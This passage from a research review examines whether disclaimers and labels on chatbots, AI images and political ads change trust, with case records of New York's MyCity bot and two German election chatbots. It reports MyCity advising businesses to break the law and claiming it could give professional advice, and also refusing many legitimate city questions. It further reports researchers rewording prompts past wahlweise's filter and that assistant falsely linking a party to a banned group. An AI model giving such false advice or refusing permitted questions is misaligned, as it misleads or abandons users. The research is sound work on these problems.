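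Now suppose users accept 90% of answers when there are no flags, and that with flags they accept 50% of flagged answers and 94% of unflagged ones. These figures are also invented. The flags reduce the number of wrong answers users accept from about 125 to 112 and raise the number of right answers they accept from about 775 to 809. If the flags caught only 5% of errors, users would accept about 3 more wrong answers than without flags, but still about 34 more right ones.

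The implied truth effect is therefore less worrying for a fairly accurate chatbot than for a feed full of false news, because most of the extra trust goes to correct answers. It could still be a problem for voting deadlines, where a wrong answer does the most harm. Users may also stop checking unflagged answers, including outdated ones that a flag based on the model's confidence would tend to miss.

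Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. They stamped 12 of the 16 true headlines "TRUE" and 12 of the false ones "FALSE", so that a missing stamp clearly meant nobody had checked the headline. Willingness to share unstamped false headlines fell to 26.9%, slightly below the control group's level, but people also became less willing to share unstamped true headlines.

A chatbot could do something similar by marking deadlines it has confirmed on the state's election website and saying when it has not checked. Users would lose some trust in correct answers that the chatbot could not check, but they would know more clearly which answers to check themselves.

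### Labels on AI-written headlines

Readers tend to treat an AI-generated label as a sign of lower quality. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 16 headlines to 1,976 Americans in 2023. Half were true, and for each story participants saw either the original headline or a version by ChatGPT. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for labeling it "False".

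The AI-generated label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it did not help people tell them apart. It also lowered ratings when the researchers deliberately put it on headlines written by humans. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as more accurate than the originals by 0.23 points on a six-point scale. The label removed almost all of that advantage (0.21 points).

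A second experiment in 2024, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, helps explain why. The label "AI-generated" had no significant effect when participants read that it meant an AI had only polished a journalist's text, or that an AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It lowered ratings when they read that an AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and by about the same amount when they read no definition. People seem to assume that the label means full automation.

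This effect is unlikely to occur with chatbots, since users already know that an AI wrote the whole answer. It could occur with AI summaries above search results, which some readers may mistake for text from a website. A label on those summaries would probably reduce trust slightly in both accurate and inaccurate ones.

Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect of "AI-generated" labels on unlabeled headlines in either experiment. This is compatible with the implied truth effect, because readers probably take a missing "AI-generated" label to mean that a human wrote the headline, not that anyone has verified it.

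Later research has had mixed results. The Debrief reports on a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which labeling content as AI-generated made scientific misinformation more credible and correct information less credible. The study concerned Chinese social media, where people tend to view AI more favorably than in the West, so the result may not hold elsewhere. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which labeling political arguments as AI-generated made them less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues did not find this effect when they tested labels on policy messages.

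### What a label on an image should say

A label on an AI-generated image can describe how the image was made or warn that it could mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online*, by Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, compared these approaches in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. One post implied that Donald Trump had confronted police during his arrest, and another that Joe Biden had become a Buddhist.

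In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, labeling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations, slightly less than the sum of the two messages' separate effects.

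The AI-generated label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post. It did give them a better idea of how the image was made, which is all a label about origin is meant to do. The wording should therefore depend on the purpose. An operator who wants people to doubt a fake photograph should label it as misleading rather than expect them to infer this from the word "AI".

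That advice only works for images that the operator knows to be misleading. Every image in these experiments was misleading, so the results can't show how the labels would affect trust in an honest illustration. Many AI-generated images are harmless, and labeling them all the same way could make people doubt accurate ones too. Altay and Gilardi cite research in which people who learned about deepfakes (realistic fake videos) became more likely to think that any video was fake, including real ones, much as general warnings make people doubt true headlines.

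Some participants also said they had missed the label, a small banner below the image, even though they saw only one post. More people would probably miss it in a busy feed or under a long chatbot answer.

### Discrediting the AI and correcting the claim

People can keep relying on information after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether lowering people's trust in AI would protect them from a misleading article. In the first of two experiments, 603 Americans read either an article by ChatGPT in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone, or an unrelated article about a retired radio host. They then rated how much they agreed with statements about trickle-down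 economics and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

A misleading article changed people's views whether its byline named ChatGPT or a human, "Alex Kennedy". Before reading the article, some of the people who saw ChatGPT's byline read a 174-word passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and make false claims. Others read a passage praising AI, and another group saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article.

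The critical passage lowered trust in AI-generated information, but people who read it relied on the article about as much as those who saw no warning. Neither the praise nor the disclaimer had a significant effect on trust or reliance. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the disclaimer removed about 10% of the article's influence, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero or about half.

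In the second experiment, with 620 Americans, the article contained evidence invented by ChatGPT, such as a professor who had supposedly shown that tax incentives raised patent filings by 30%. The new critical passage was longer and warned specifically about fake experts and statistics, and about people using AI to mislead others on purpose. Some participants instead read a 77-word debunking after the article. It told them that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it described the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. Another group read both the critical passage and the debunking.

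The published statistics allow a rough estimate of how much of the article's influence each method removed:

| Method | Share of the article's influence removed |
|---|---|
| Critical passage about AI, before the article | about 30% (not significant) |
| Debunking, after the article | about 43% |
| Both | about 76% |

Spearing and colleagues conclude that only the combination eliminated the article's influence, but "eliminated" is too strong. People who read both passages still agreed with the article's claims somewhat more than people who had never read the article, though the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

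Used alone, debunking had a significant effect and the critical passage did not, but the difference between them was not itself significant. The critical passage may well have helped a little in the second experiment. It mentioned people with hidden agendas, which made its wording closer to that of the persuasion warnings that halved a chatbot's influence in other studies.

Still, general distrust of AI did not protect people much. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants became suspicious but did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. The debunking gave them some of that knowledge.

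Attacks on a source can work better when they are more specific. Spearing and colleagues contrast their results with those of *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024), which found that people relied less on misinformation after learning that its source had a conflict of interest or a poor record. The 2024 experiments used everyday events, such as a restaurant closing, for which people could easily think of other explanations.

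Once an operator finds an error in its chatbot's answers, it could correct the error for people who saw it as well as fix future answers. For example, if a chatbot had given people the wrong registration deadline, it could show them the right date and a link to the official page the next time they opened it. On Spearing's evidence, that would probably help them more than a stronger disclaimer would have. However, the operator might not find the error, and some people might not return before the deadline.

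Spearing and colleagues tested only misleading articles, so they can't tell how much their critical passage would have reduced belief in accurate ones. Their participants also read finished texts and had no chance to question the AI.

### Fact-checks written by an AI

An AI can also supply the label. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 check 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some of the 2,159 American participants saw its verdicts, and others saw fact-checks by humans. One set of participants said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

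Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's verdicts narrowed it by 4.5 points, a change that could be due to chance. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four of them false and said it was unsure about the other 13. Human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed.

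ChatGPT's mistakes made people's beliefs less accurate. Belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when its answer was "unsure." The second result resembles the implied truth effect. ChatGPT labeled so many headlines false that people may have taken "unsure" as a mild endorsement.

If so, that was reasonable, since 13 of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about were true. A reader who disbelieved every headline that ChatGPT called false and believed all the others would have been right about 34 of the 40. ChatGPT's verdicts therefore contained useful information, but participants could hardly use it because nobody had told them what "unsure" usually meant.

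ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and a current chatbot that searches the web would probably confirm many more true headlines. But "unsure" would still be hard to interpret. If a political chatbot says it is unsure about an answer, users need to know whether such answers are usually right or usually wrong, and the operator can find that out only by testing them.

Making the checks optional did not help either. Participants who had to click a button to see ChatGPT's verdict showed about the same discernment as people who saw no fact-checks. About half of those with the button opened nearly all the verdicts, while the rest opened only a few. Participants were no more likely to open the verdict on a false headline than on a true one.

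## What people notice and what they say they do

Most people overlook or forget the small notices attached to political advertisements. They probably overlook or forget a line such as "AI can make mistakes" nearly as often, though researchers do not seem to have published an eye-tracking study of chatbots' disclaimers. Larger type could help people who never see a disclaimer, but not those who read it and carry on as before.

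### Labels on political advertisements

Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible transparency*, recorded the eye movements of 177 students scrolling through a made-up Facebook feed of six ordinary posts and one advertisement from a German party. The advertisement carried Facebook's old label ("sponsored"), its newer one ("sponsored – paid for by" the party) or the newer wording in a blue frame the researchers had designed to stand out. Afterwards, the students said how many posts had been sponsored.

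| Label | Looked at the label | Answered correctly | Correct among those who looked | Correct among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 36% | 10% | 5% | 12% |
| "Sponsored – paid for by" the party | 41% | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| The same words in a blue frame | 43% | 49% | 73% | 30% |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. With Facebook's own labels, students who looked at the label were hardly more likely to answer correctly than students who didn't, so many of the correct answers may have been guesses. Those who looked did so for more than a second on average, long enough to read the words, but they apparently retained nothing from the label. With the blue frame, students answered correctly much more often, even when their eyes never rested on the words, perhaps because they saw the border out of the corner of their eye.

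Jost and colleagues' sample is too small to support their conclusion that a more prominent label does not attract more attention. Only about 35 students saw the framed label, so the frame could have raised the share who looked at the label by 25 percentage points without the study detecting it. The memory question was also hard, because a student who noticed the label but thought there had been two advertisements counted as wrong.

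In an eye-tracking experiment with 120 Facebook users, Binford and coauthors found that people looked at Facebook's newer label, but its wording did not help them work out who had paid for the advertisement.

People can miss even large text notices. Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels*, showed 2,424 people a Dutch trade union's video about the minimum wage. Most groups saw a notice about who had paid for the video, whom it targeted or whether it was accurate. The text notices appeared for ten seconds in large white letters on a black background, but most people missed most of them. People did notice two long notices that filled two screens each, and traffic lights that rated the video's accuracy. A red or orange light also made the video less credible. But someone has to check the content before it can be given a traffic light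 or a fact-check tag.

The position of a notice also affects whether people see it. *Shielding citizens?* (2024), which appears to analyze part of the same Dutch experiment, cites an eye-tracking study by Wojdynski and Evans in which 90% of people looked at a notice in the middle of the screen, 60% at one at the bottom and 40% at one at the top. ChatGPT's disclaimer is at the bottom, below the box where the user types. People have to look near it to ask a question, but they have no reason to look there while they read the answer.

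### AI-generated labels on campaign videos

Scott Brennen's team at New York University tested the labels that Michigan and Florida require on political ads made with AI. The labels had only small effects on viewers' opinions of the candidates. Brennen told Marketplace that this was partly because many viewers had not noticed the label (*AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, 2024). According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, as many as 37% did not recall any wording about AI.

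Some of that 37% may have read the label and correctly answered a question about AI wording, because Michigan's label warns that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and doesn't mention AI. Brennen also found that people who saw this label generally guessed that the candidate had used video editing.

A study by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation recorded viewers' reactions moment by moment as they watched a mock mayoral ad. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that when an AI-generated label appeared, approval immediately fell sharply and viewers paid closer attention to the video. The label reduced trust when it was in large type, and many viewers missed it when it was in small type. The consultants who funded the research have an interest in showing that labels do harm, but the pattern is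 plausible. It also suggests caution about making every label bigger, because viewers became more mistrustful even when the ad contained no AI-generated material.

Jansen and Krämer (2023), in *Empty Transparency?*, found that notices telling people an advertisement was targeted at them had only small, non-significant effects. Most participants did not recall the notice, which Jansen and Krämer suggest may explain this result. If so, the experiment shows little about how the notice would affect people who read it.

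### Notices inside chatbots

The best figures on chatbots come from people's memories, which are unreliable. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British experiment, described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, nearly everyone who saw only the AI-generated label remembered it, and 79.1% of those who saw the longer card remembered that it disclosed the chatbot's aim. But 29.5% of the people who saw no label also said they remembered one. They may have assumed that chatbots always carry one. In the Dutch study, 34 people, about a quarter of the control group, also reported a notice they had never seen.

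False memories matter little when nearly everyone remembers a notice, but they can account for most of a weak result. Suppose 40% of a chatbot's users said they had seen its disclaimer, and 29.5% would have said so even without one. Of the remaining 70.5%, only about 15% (10.5 out of 70.5) would have remembered a disclaimer because there was one. A survey that asks users whether they noticed a disclaimer will therefore overstate how many did, unless it also asks people who were never shown one.

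Making people acknowledge a warning doesn't guarantee they will act on it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 669 people edited paragraphs that an AI had written for them. Some had to dismiss a pop-up warning before editing and again before choosing between the AI's version and their own. Depending on the group, the warning covered changes that earlier writers had disliked, such as making a political opinion seem more extreme, changes they had welcomed, such as making the text clearer, or both.

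Without a pop-up, writers edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. None of the pop-ups changed either figure significantly. Perhaps the writers already knew that the AI altered their views and accepted this in return for clearer prose. They may also have closed the pop-up without reading it, as people do with cookie notices. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because a click doesn't show whether the writer read the pop-up.

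Evidence from everyday use is even scarcer. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 116 students and employees of a German university who regularly used both ChatGPT and the university's own chatbot. ChatGPT displayed its disclaimer permanently, while the university's chatbot showed one only on the login page. People reported being about equally careful with both (p = 0.19). They also reported noticing fewer hallucinations in the university's chatbot, although both used GPT-4o by default.

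The comparison doesn't establish that people overlooked more errors because the disclaimer was out of sight. The university's chatbot also carried the university's logo, ran on a setting that makes answers less variable, and served somewhat different purposes, and the study did not randomly assign people to a chatbot. The result on carefulness is also weak, because Hannig and colleagues averaged answers to three questions that were only loosely related: whether people check answers elsewhere, reword prompts, and avoid the chatbot when accuracy matters. A real difference in one of these habits could easily have disappeared in the average.

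### When a warning becomes familiar

A disclaimer can lose its effect over time because people get used to a message that never changes. It can also lose its effect through what Bo and colleagues call alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. Someone who asks a chatbot two questions a day will have its disclaimer on screen more than 700 times a year.

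Alarm fatigue should be especially strong with a fairly accurate tool. In Dewey Digital's October sample, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, so a warning on every answer would have appeared on about 95 in 100 answers without one. Users will not recognize all of the other five as wrong, and any error they miss will seem like another false alarm. They will therefore learn to ignore the disclaimer faster when the chatbot's mistakes are more convincing.

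Changing the disclaimer's color, wording or position from time to time might counteract habituation by making people read it again, but it would not counteract alarm fatigue, because the disclaimer would still appear just as often on answers that don't need it. A warning that appears only on doubtful answers should suffer less from both problems, because users would see it less often and it would be justified more often.

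To test these predictions, researchers would need to follow the same users for several weeks, randomly vary the disclaimer's appearance, and record whether users open sources or leave to check an answer. Chatbot companies could already run such a test.

### What people say about checking

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, with mostly open-ended questions about their experiences with ChatGPT. Among the 187 who had used such tools, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one.

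The 49% whose trust stayed the same were not necessarily complacent. Some may already have had low trust, and one participant reported having been "very skeptical from the beginning". Others had never knowingly encountered a hallucination. Only 68% were sure that they had, and 14% could not tell.

Some participants lost trust while filling in the survey because it showed them an example of a hallucination. "Damn, now I have even less trust," wrote one, who had been using ChatGPT to summarize a lot of texts. A single concrete example had apparently reduced their trust when the permanent disclaimer had not. Clear warnings about the tools' unreliability were suggested by 16% of participants, including one who asked for "a prominent indication that hallucinations may occur". ChatGPT already displayed a warning like this, so these people had either missed it or did not consider it prominent.

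In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents said they always verified what ChatGPT told them, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. Other surveys they cite suggest that people check less. In one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and in one by EY, fewer than a third of users regularly checked it (27% in Germany). The difference may be due to who answered, since Ryser's team recruited through a university, LinkedIn and email. The wording of the questions also matters, because someone who usually checks but once skipped it at work could truthfully report checking in one survey and not checking in another.

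People's accounts are not always consistent either. Some of Ryser's participants said they always verified answers but also admitted accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. They may not think summaries need verifying. That would be a problem for a manifesto chatbot, whose answers are mostly summaries.

Many people who check selectively decide by how important the answer is, which makes sense, but others decide by how the answer looks. "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me," one participant wrote. People who check this way catch absurd answers but miss a wrong deadline that sounds plausible.

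Browser logs from *The Decision to Verify* show that 41% of participants consulted an ordinary website for every question and 32% never did. The share who always checked is close to Ryser's 38%, but the share who never checked is almost three times Ryser's. The difference does not prove that people exaggerate how often they check, because the two studies involved different people and tasks. The logged participants also had a search button next to the chatbot, so they probably checked more than they would have at home.

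To learn how far self-reports can be trusted, researchers would have to compare what people say they do with what the same people actually do, and neither study did this. Ryser and colleagues suggest using chat logs for this. Chat logs alone wouldn't show whether someone checked a date on the state's website in another tab, so researchers would also need browser records.

### A rating with no zero point

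*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) illustrates how badly wrong self-reports can be when people judge a disclaimer's influence on themselves. In this small exploratory study, 52 people read short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine or AI. Each paragraph had either no disclaimer or one in small type at the end, in bold type at the end, or in a banner at the top. After each paragraph, readers rated "how much the disclaimer influenced your opinion" from 1 (no influence at all) to 5 (very strong influence).

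| Disclaimer | Average rating of its influence |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Small type at the end | 3.23 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |
| Bold type at the end | 3.40 |

When a paragraph had no disclaimer, people should have rated the disclaimer's influence at 1, but the average was 3.12, so the ratings measured something other than influence. Each person rated several paragraphs, most of them with disclaimers, and may have answered from a general impression. People may also have picked the middle of the scale because the question made no sense without a disclaimer. Whatever the reason, a rating of 3.4 does not mean "moderate influence". At most, the ratings show how far the scores for real disclaimers differed from 3.12. The largest difference was 0.28 points, which was not statistically significant.

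The same flaw undermines the study's claim to have found signs of habituation. Banners above the AI paragraphs scored 3.11, a hundredth of a point below the score for no disclaimer, and Todkar takes this as a hint that people had learned to ignore them. A difference that small is meaningless on this scale, and the study did not measure whether anyone noticed the banners.

Todkar also collected a better measure, readers' ratings of their trust in each paragraph. Comparing the ratings for paragraphs with and without a disclaimer would have tested its effect without asking readers to explain their own reactions. The paper reports average trust by subject and writing style, but not by whether a paragraph had a disclaimer.

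Some participants commented that disclaimers made the AI seem honest or aware of its limits, and one said this increased their confidence in the information. These remarks are consistent with the honesty-signal hypothesis, but they are anecdotes and don't establish how common this reaction is or whether disclaimers raise trust on average.

### From forced reading to small print

Researchers made their persuasion warnings almost impossible to miss because they could not test the effect of a message that nobody read. The same wording would probably have less effect in small print.

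If a warning affects only the people who notice it, its overall effect is roughly the share who notice it multiplied by its effect on them. Dobber's results give some support to that assumption, since people who missed a notice had much the same attitudes as people who had not been shown one. The British persuasion warning halved the chatbot's influence on the whole group, 79.1% of whom remembered the warning. If it worked only on those who remembered it, it cut the chatbot's influence on them by about 63%.

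The next table applies that 63% to the rates of looking and remembering that Jost and colleagues measured.

| Share who notice the warning | Basis for the share | Cut in the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | Remembered the label in a blue frame | 31% |
| 41% | Looked at Facebook's newer label | 26% |
| 18% | Remembered Facebook's newer label | 11% |
| 10% | Remembered Facebook's old label | 6% |

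So a warning that halves persuasion in an experiment might reduce it by between a twentieth and a third in ordinary use. If the British warning also affected the people who forgot it, all four reductions would be about a fifth smaller.

The real figures could be even lower. People who read small print are probably more cautious than average, so the warning would reach those who need it least. But a chatbot's users get many chances to see its warning. If everyone had an independent 18% chance of noticing it in each session, 86% would notice it at least once in ten sessions. Habituation would lower that number, and someone who read the warning last month may not think of it during today's conversation.

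Because people pay little attention to small print, experiments on it also have to be very large. Detecting an 11% cut as reliably as a 50% cut takes about 20 times as many participants, or roughly 10,000 per group instead of the 500 in the British experiment.

Operators can avoid much of this loss by showing the warning on its own before a political conversation starts, as the researchers did. In the British experiment, only five of the 1,025 people who reached one of the cards quit while it was on the screen. Participants were being paid to continue, however, and a voter with a quick question might be less patient.

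Displaying a general disclaimer more prominently would help much less. Kıyak and colleagues prominently displayed "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and it had no measurable effect on the medical students' decisions.

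## Records of tools in public use

Journalists, auditors and researchers have documented several AI tools after their release, in one case over more than two years. No operator withheld the disclaimer from a random group of users, so these records can't show what people would have done without one. They are more useful for comparing disclaimers with other ways an operator can deal with wrong answers, such as correcting them or refusing to answer.

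### New York City's MyCity chatbot

Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, announced the MyCity chatbot in October 2023, though the city's comptroller dates the launch to September. The bot ran on Microsoft's AI service and answered business owners' questions about city rules. A press release promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", while a note on the bot's page warned that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content".

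On March 29, 2024, the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY reported that New York City's AI chatbot was encouraging businesses to break the law. The Markup's follow-up article, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, lists some of the chatbot's answers: employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two practices are illegal in New York, and the third is legal only in rare circumstances.

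The city rewrote the warning within a week but left the bot online. It later also changed the answers, the range of questions and the conditions of use.

| Period | Warning on the bot's page | Other changes | Problems on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 to March 2024 | "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content" | None on record | Advice to break the law |
| From April 2024 | "a beta product"; "Always double-check"; not for "legal or professional advice" | Better answers to some questions; apparent limits on others | False answers in the first days after the change |
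| 2025 | In beta testing; may be inaccurate or incomplete | City service information added in March | Refusals and inconsistent answers |
| Early 2026 | "ask an NYC government question only"; may "occasionally" be inaccurate or incomplete | Users had to accept the bot's limitations first | The new mayor called it "functionally unusable" |
| From February 4, 2026 | "beta test has ended" | Bot removed; page points to NYC.gov | |

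The April 2024 warning was better than "Check important info" because it told people to check answers using the links provided or the MyCity Business website. But an owner who followed that advice had to read the web pages that the bot was supposed to make unnecessary. The instruction not to treat answers as legal advice was even harder to follow, because the city had built the bot to answer legal questions, such as whether an employer may take tips.

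The bot also contradicted its own warning. When The Markup asked whether it could use the bot for professional business advice, the bot answered, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." Anyone who read the disclaimer and asked the bot about it would have been reassured. Operators can reduce this risk by repeating the disclaimer in the model's hidden instructions and testing whether the answers agree with it.

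City officials were promoting the bot at the same time. In March 2024, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, told a panel that it had "garnered trust". He also said that what happened to an airline, which was sued after its chatbot gave a wrong answer, "can't happen to government". Business owners who heard this had little reason to take the bot's disclaimer seriously.

### The warning, the repairs and the refusals

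Nobody recorded whether the new disclaimer changed what business owners did. The Markup's journalists tested the bot's answers, which were still wrong after the change, but did not study its users. The city could have compared how often people opened the links before and after the disclaimer changed, but the result would have been hard to interpret because the news coverage appeared at almost the same time and gave its readers a separate reason to doubt the bot.

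The record of the requirement that users accept the bot's limitations has the same gap. The requirement ensured that every user at least clicked past a warning. In the writing experiment with pop-up warnings, having to dismiss a notice did not measurably change people's choices.

Repairs have a clear advantage over warnings because they protect people who never read the warning. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that officials improved some of the answers. The comptroller's staff tested the bot in 2025, including on problems that journalists had reported. The failures they describe in detail are refusals and inconsistencies, not advice to break the law. This suggests that the repairs removed some of the worst answers, though the staff did not publish a full before-and-after comparison.

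The limits on questions also reduced the risk of wrong answers, but they blocked many legitimate questions. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes an internal review of 48 questions that the bot should have answered. The bot left 23 unanswered, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. It responded to some questions about trash collection, business licenses and cash assistance by saying that its knowledge was "currently limited to New York City government topics", although all three are such topics.

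Small differences in wording could determine whether someone got help. The auditors asked about putting out a restaurant's trash and got a refusal, then asked again and got a detailed answer. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" produced nothing useful, while "5 year old kid" worked. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the result. The auditors point out that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English. A warning that answers may be wrong would not have helped users who got no answer.

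City technology officials told the auditors that generative AI may not always be consistent. They said they had fixed some problems and added a disclaimer that the bot was in beta testing. They had no plans to end the beta phase, which had already lasted about two years. "Beta" normally means that a product is unfinished and will improve. A beta label with no end date becomes another general disclaimer and may wrongly lead users to expect a better version.

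The auditors recommended structured tests to find flaws in the bot. The technology office replied that it already ran such tests, but supplied only a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

### Two ways to count the bot's mistakes

The technology office said the bot's answers were more than 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller objected that the office had calculated this from the prompts it had recorded, not from all the questions people asked. Calculated from all questions, accuracy in August 2025 would have been between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office also left out answers it had classed as having "Room for Improvement".

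If the comptroller's range is right, between 7% and 15% of questions failed. A general disclaimer would then be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did at least 6 to 13 times as much damage as the loss of a right one. That is plausible for advice on wages or tips, where following a wrong answer can mean breaking the law, but less so for trash collection times. Some of the failures may have been refusals rather than wrong answers, which would make the disclaimer harder to justify.

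In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The comptroller reported that 71% of the ratings were negative, while the technology office said that only about 2% of all responses drew a complaint. Both calculations are correct, but neither gives the share of users who were dissatisfied. Dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating, which would make 71% too high, and the 2% figure counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

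Neither number measures overreliance. An owner who believed a false answer about tips had no reason to click "thumbs down". Ratings mostly capture refusals and obvious nonsense, so an operator could reduce complaints by making wrong answers more convincing.

Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams, decided to shut down the bot to help close a budget gap. Mamdani put its cost at around half a million dollars, and The Markup reports that its foundations alone cost nearly $600,000. By February 4, 2026, the city had taken it down, 22 months after the first reports of illegal advice. The disclaimer may have made it easier to keep a faulty tool online for so long, because officials could say they had warned people. But Adams also publicly promised to fix the bot, and it's unclear from the record which mattered more.

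### The promises of wahl.chat and wahlweise

Before Germany's federal election on February 23, 2025, two AI assistants were available to explain the parties' manifestos. Five students created wahl.chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and took further context from the search engine Perplexity. A company in Thuringia created the other, wahlweise, which used Meta's Llama. Both used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and the language model writes an answer from them.

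Shortly before the election, more than 150,000 people had used wahl.chat, according to the Technical University of Munich's article *wahl.chat*. The tool was still small next to the Wahl-O-Mat, the official voting advice application, which people used 26 million times for that election, according to the federal agency that runs it (bpb, 2026).

The wahl.chat website promised neutral answers with direct links to the sources. The wahlweise site described a "nonpartisan AI" with no opinion of its own and promised voters they could be sure of choosing "the party that truly represents your interests". No tool could guarantee that, even with perfect summaries, because voters also care about candidates, likely coalitions and whether a party will keep its word.

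The team behind wahlweise took a sensible precaution against bias by replacing the parties' names with aliases before giving their manifestos to the model. Co-founder Martin Schiele explained in heise online's *Electorally* that this made the model rely on the text instead of what it had learned about a party in training. In the same interview, published before the 2024 state elections, he said that an error-free system was not feasible. This warning was franker than the slogan on the website, but it appeared in a technology magazine, and many voters who used the tool probably never saw it.

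### The Dortmund audit

Researchers at TU Dortmund University tested both assistants in the two weeks before the vote and reported the results in *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025). Their benchmark was the 38 policy statements in the Wahl-O-Mat, which the parties themselves had marked "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". The researchers asked each assistant where five parties stood on every statement, once with a prompt that offered all three options and once with a prompt that asked only whether the party agreed or not. This made 380 questions per assistant.

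The answers from wahl.chat differed from the parties' own in 25% of cases, from 21% for the far-right AfD to 30% for the Greens. In most of these cases, either wahl.chat or the party was neutral. In 22 of the 380 cases (5.8%), wahl.chat gave the opposite of the party's answer.

The answers from wahlweise differed in 54% of cases and depended heavily on how the question was worded. The second prompt changed the answer from "agree" or "neutral" to "disagree" for 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, and changed none in the other direction. The word "not" at the end of the question probably pushed the model towards "no". A voter who used the other wording could have got a different idea of the same party.

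These figures overstate how often the assistants misread a manifesto. The Wahl-O-Mat answers don't come from the manifestos, so an assistant that summarized a manifesto perfectly would still have failed some of the Dortmund tests. Schiele had noticed the mismatch in 2024, when the wahlweise team tried the Wahl-O-Mat's questions and could not always find an answer in the parties' texts.

In one of the researchers' examples, wahl.chat answered that the Greens would probably oppose a push by Germany to abolish the higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Two days later, it answered that the available material contained no explicit position. In TU Dortmund's *TU Team Investigates Error Susceptibility of AI Voting Aids* (2025), the statistician Marlies Hafer calls both answers incorrect, since the Greens had marked "agree" on this statement.

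The second answer was arguably a good one. TU Dortmund's *Analyse von KI-Wahlhilfen* (2025) reprints the explanation the Greens gave the Wahl-O-Mat. The party backed the European Commission in its negotiations with China and called tariffs a last resort, a much less definite position than "agree". An assistant limited to the party's documents should admit when they don't settle a question. The audit counted such an admission as an error unless the party had marked "neutral", so a developer trying to score well would have had a reason to remove such admissions.

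The 54% for wahlweise has a similar weakness, because Dormuth and colleagues counted refusals and answers about missing context as "neutral". For example, the assistant's filter blocked a statement on abortion for every party, and each refusal counted as a deviation if the party had taken a side. A refusal leaves the voter uninformed, which is less harmful than a false answer.

According to wahlweise, the SPD, the chancellor's party at the time, did not support further military aid to Ukraine, although its manifesto explicitly did. The researchers could also get past the filter for extremist topics by rewording their prompts. The assistant then falsely associated the liberal FDP with a banned far-right group.

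The researchers couldn't reproduce all of their results a few days later, particularly for wahl.chat. The developers may have improved it, or the model may simply have given different answers. Either way, a published error rate for such a tool can be out of date before election day.

### Whether a careful voter could have caught the errors

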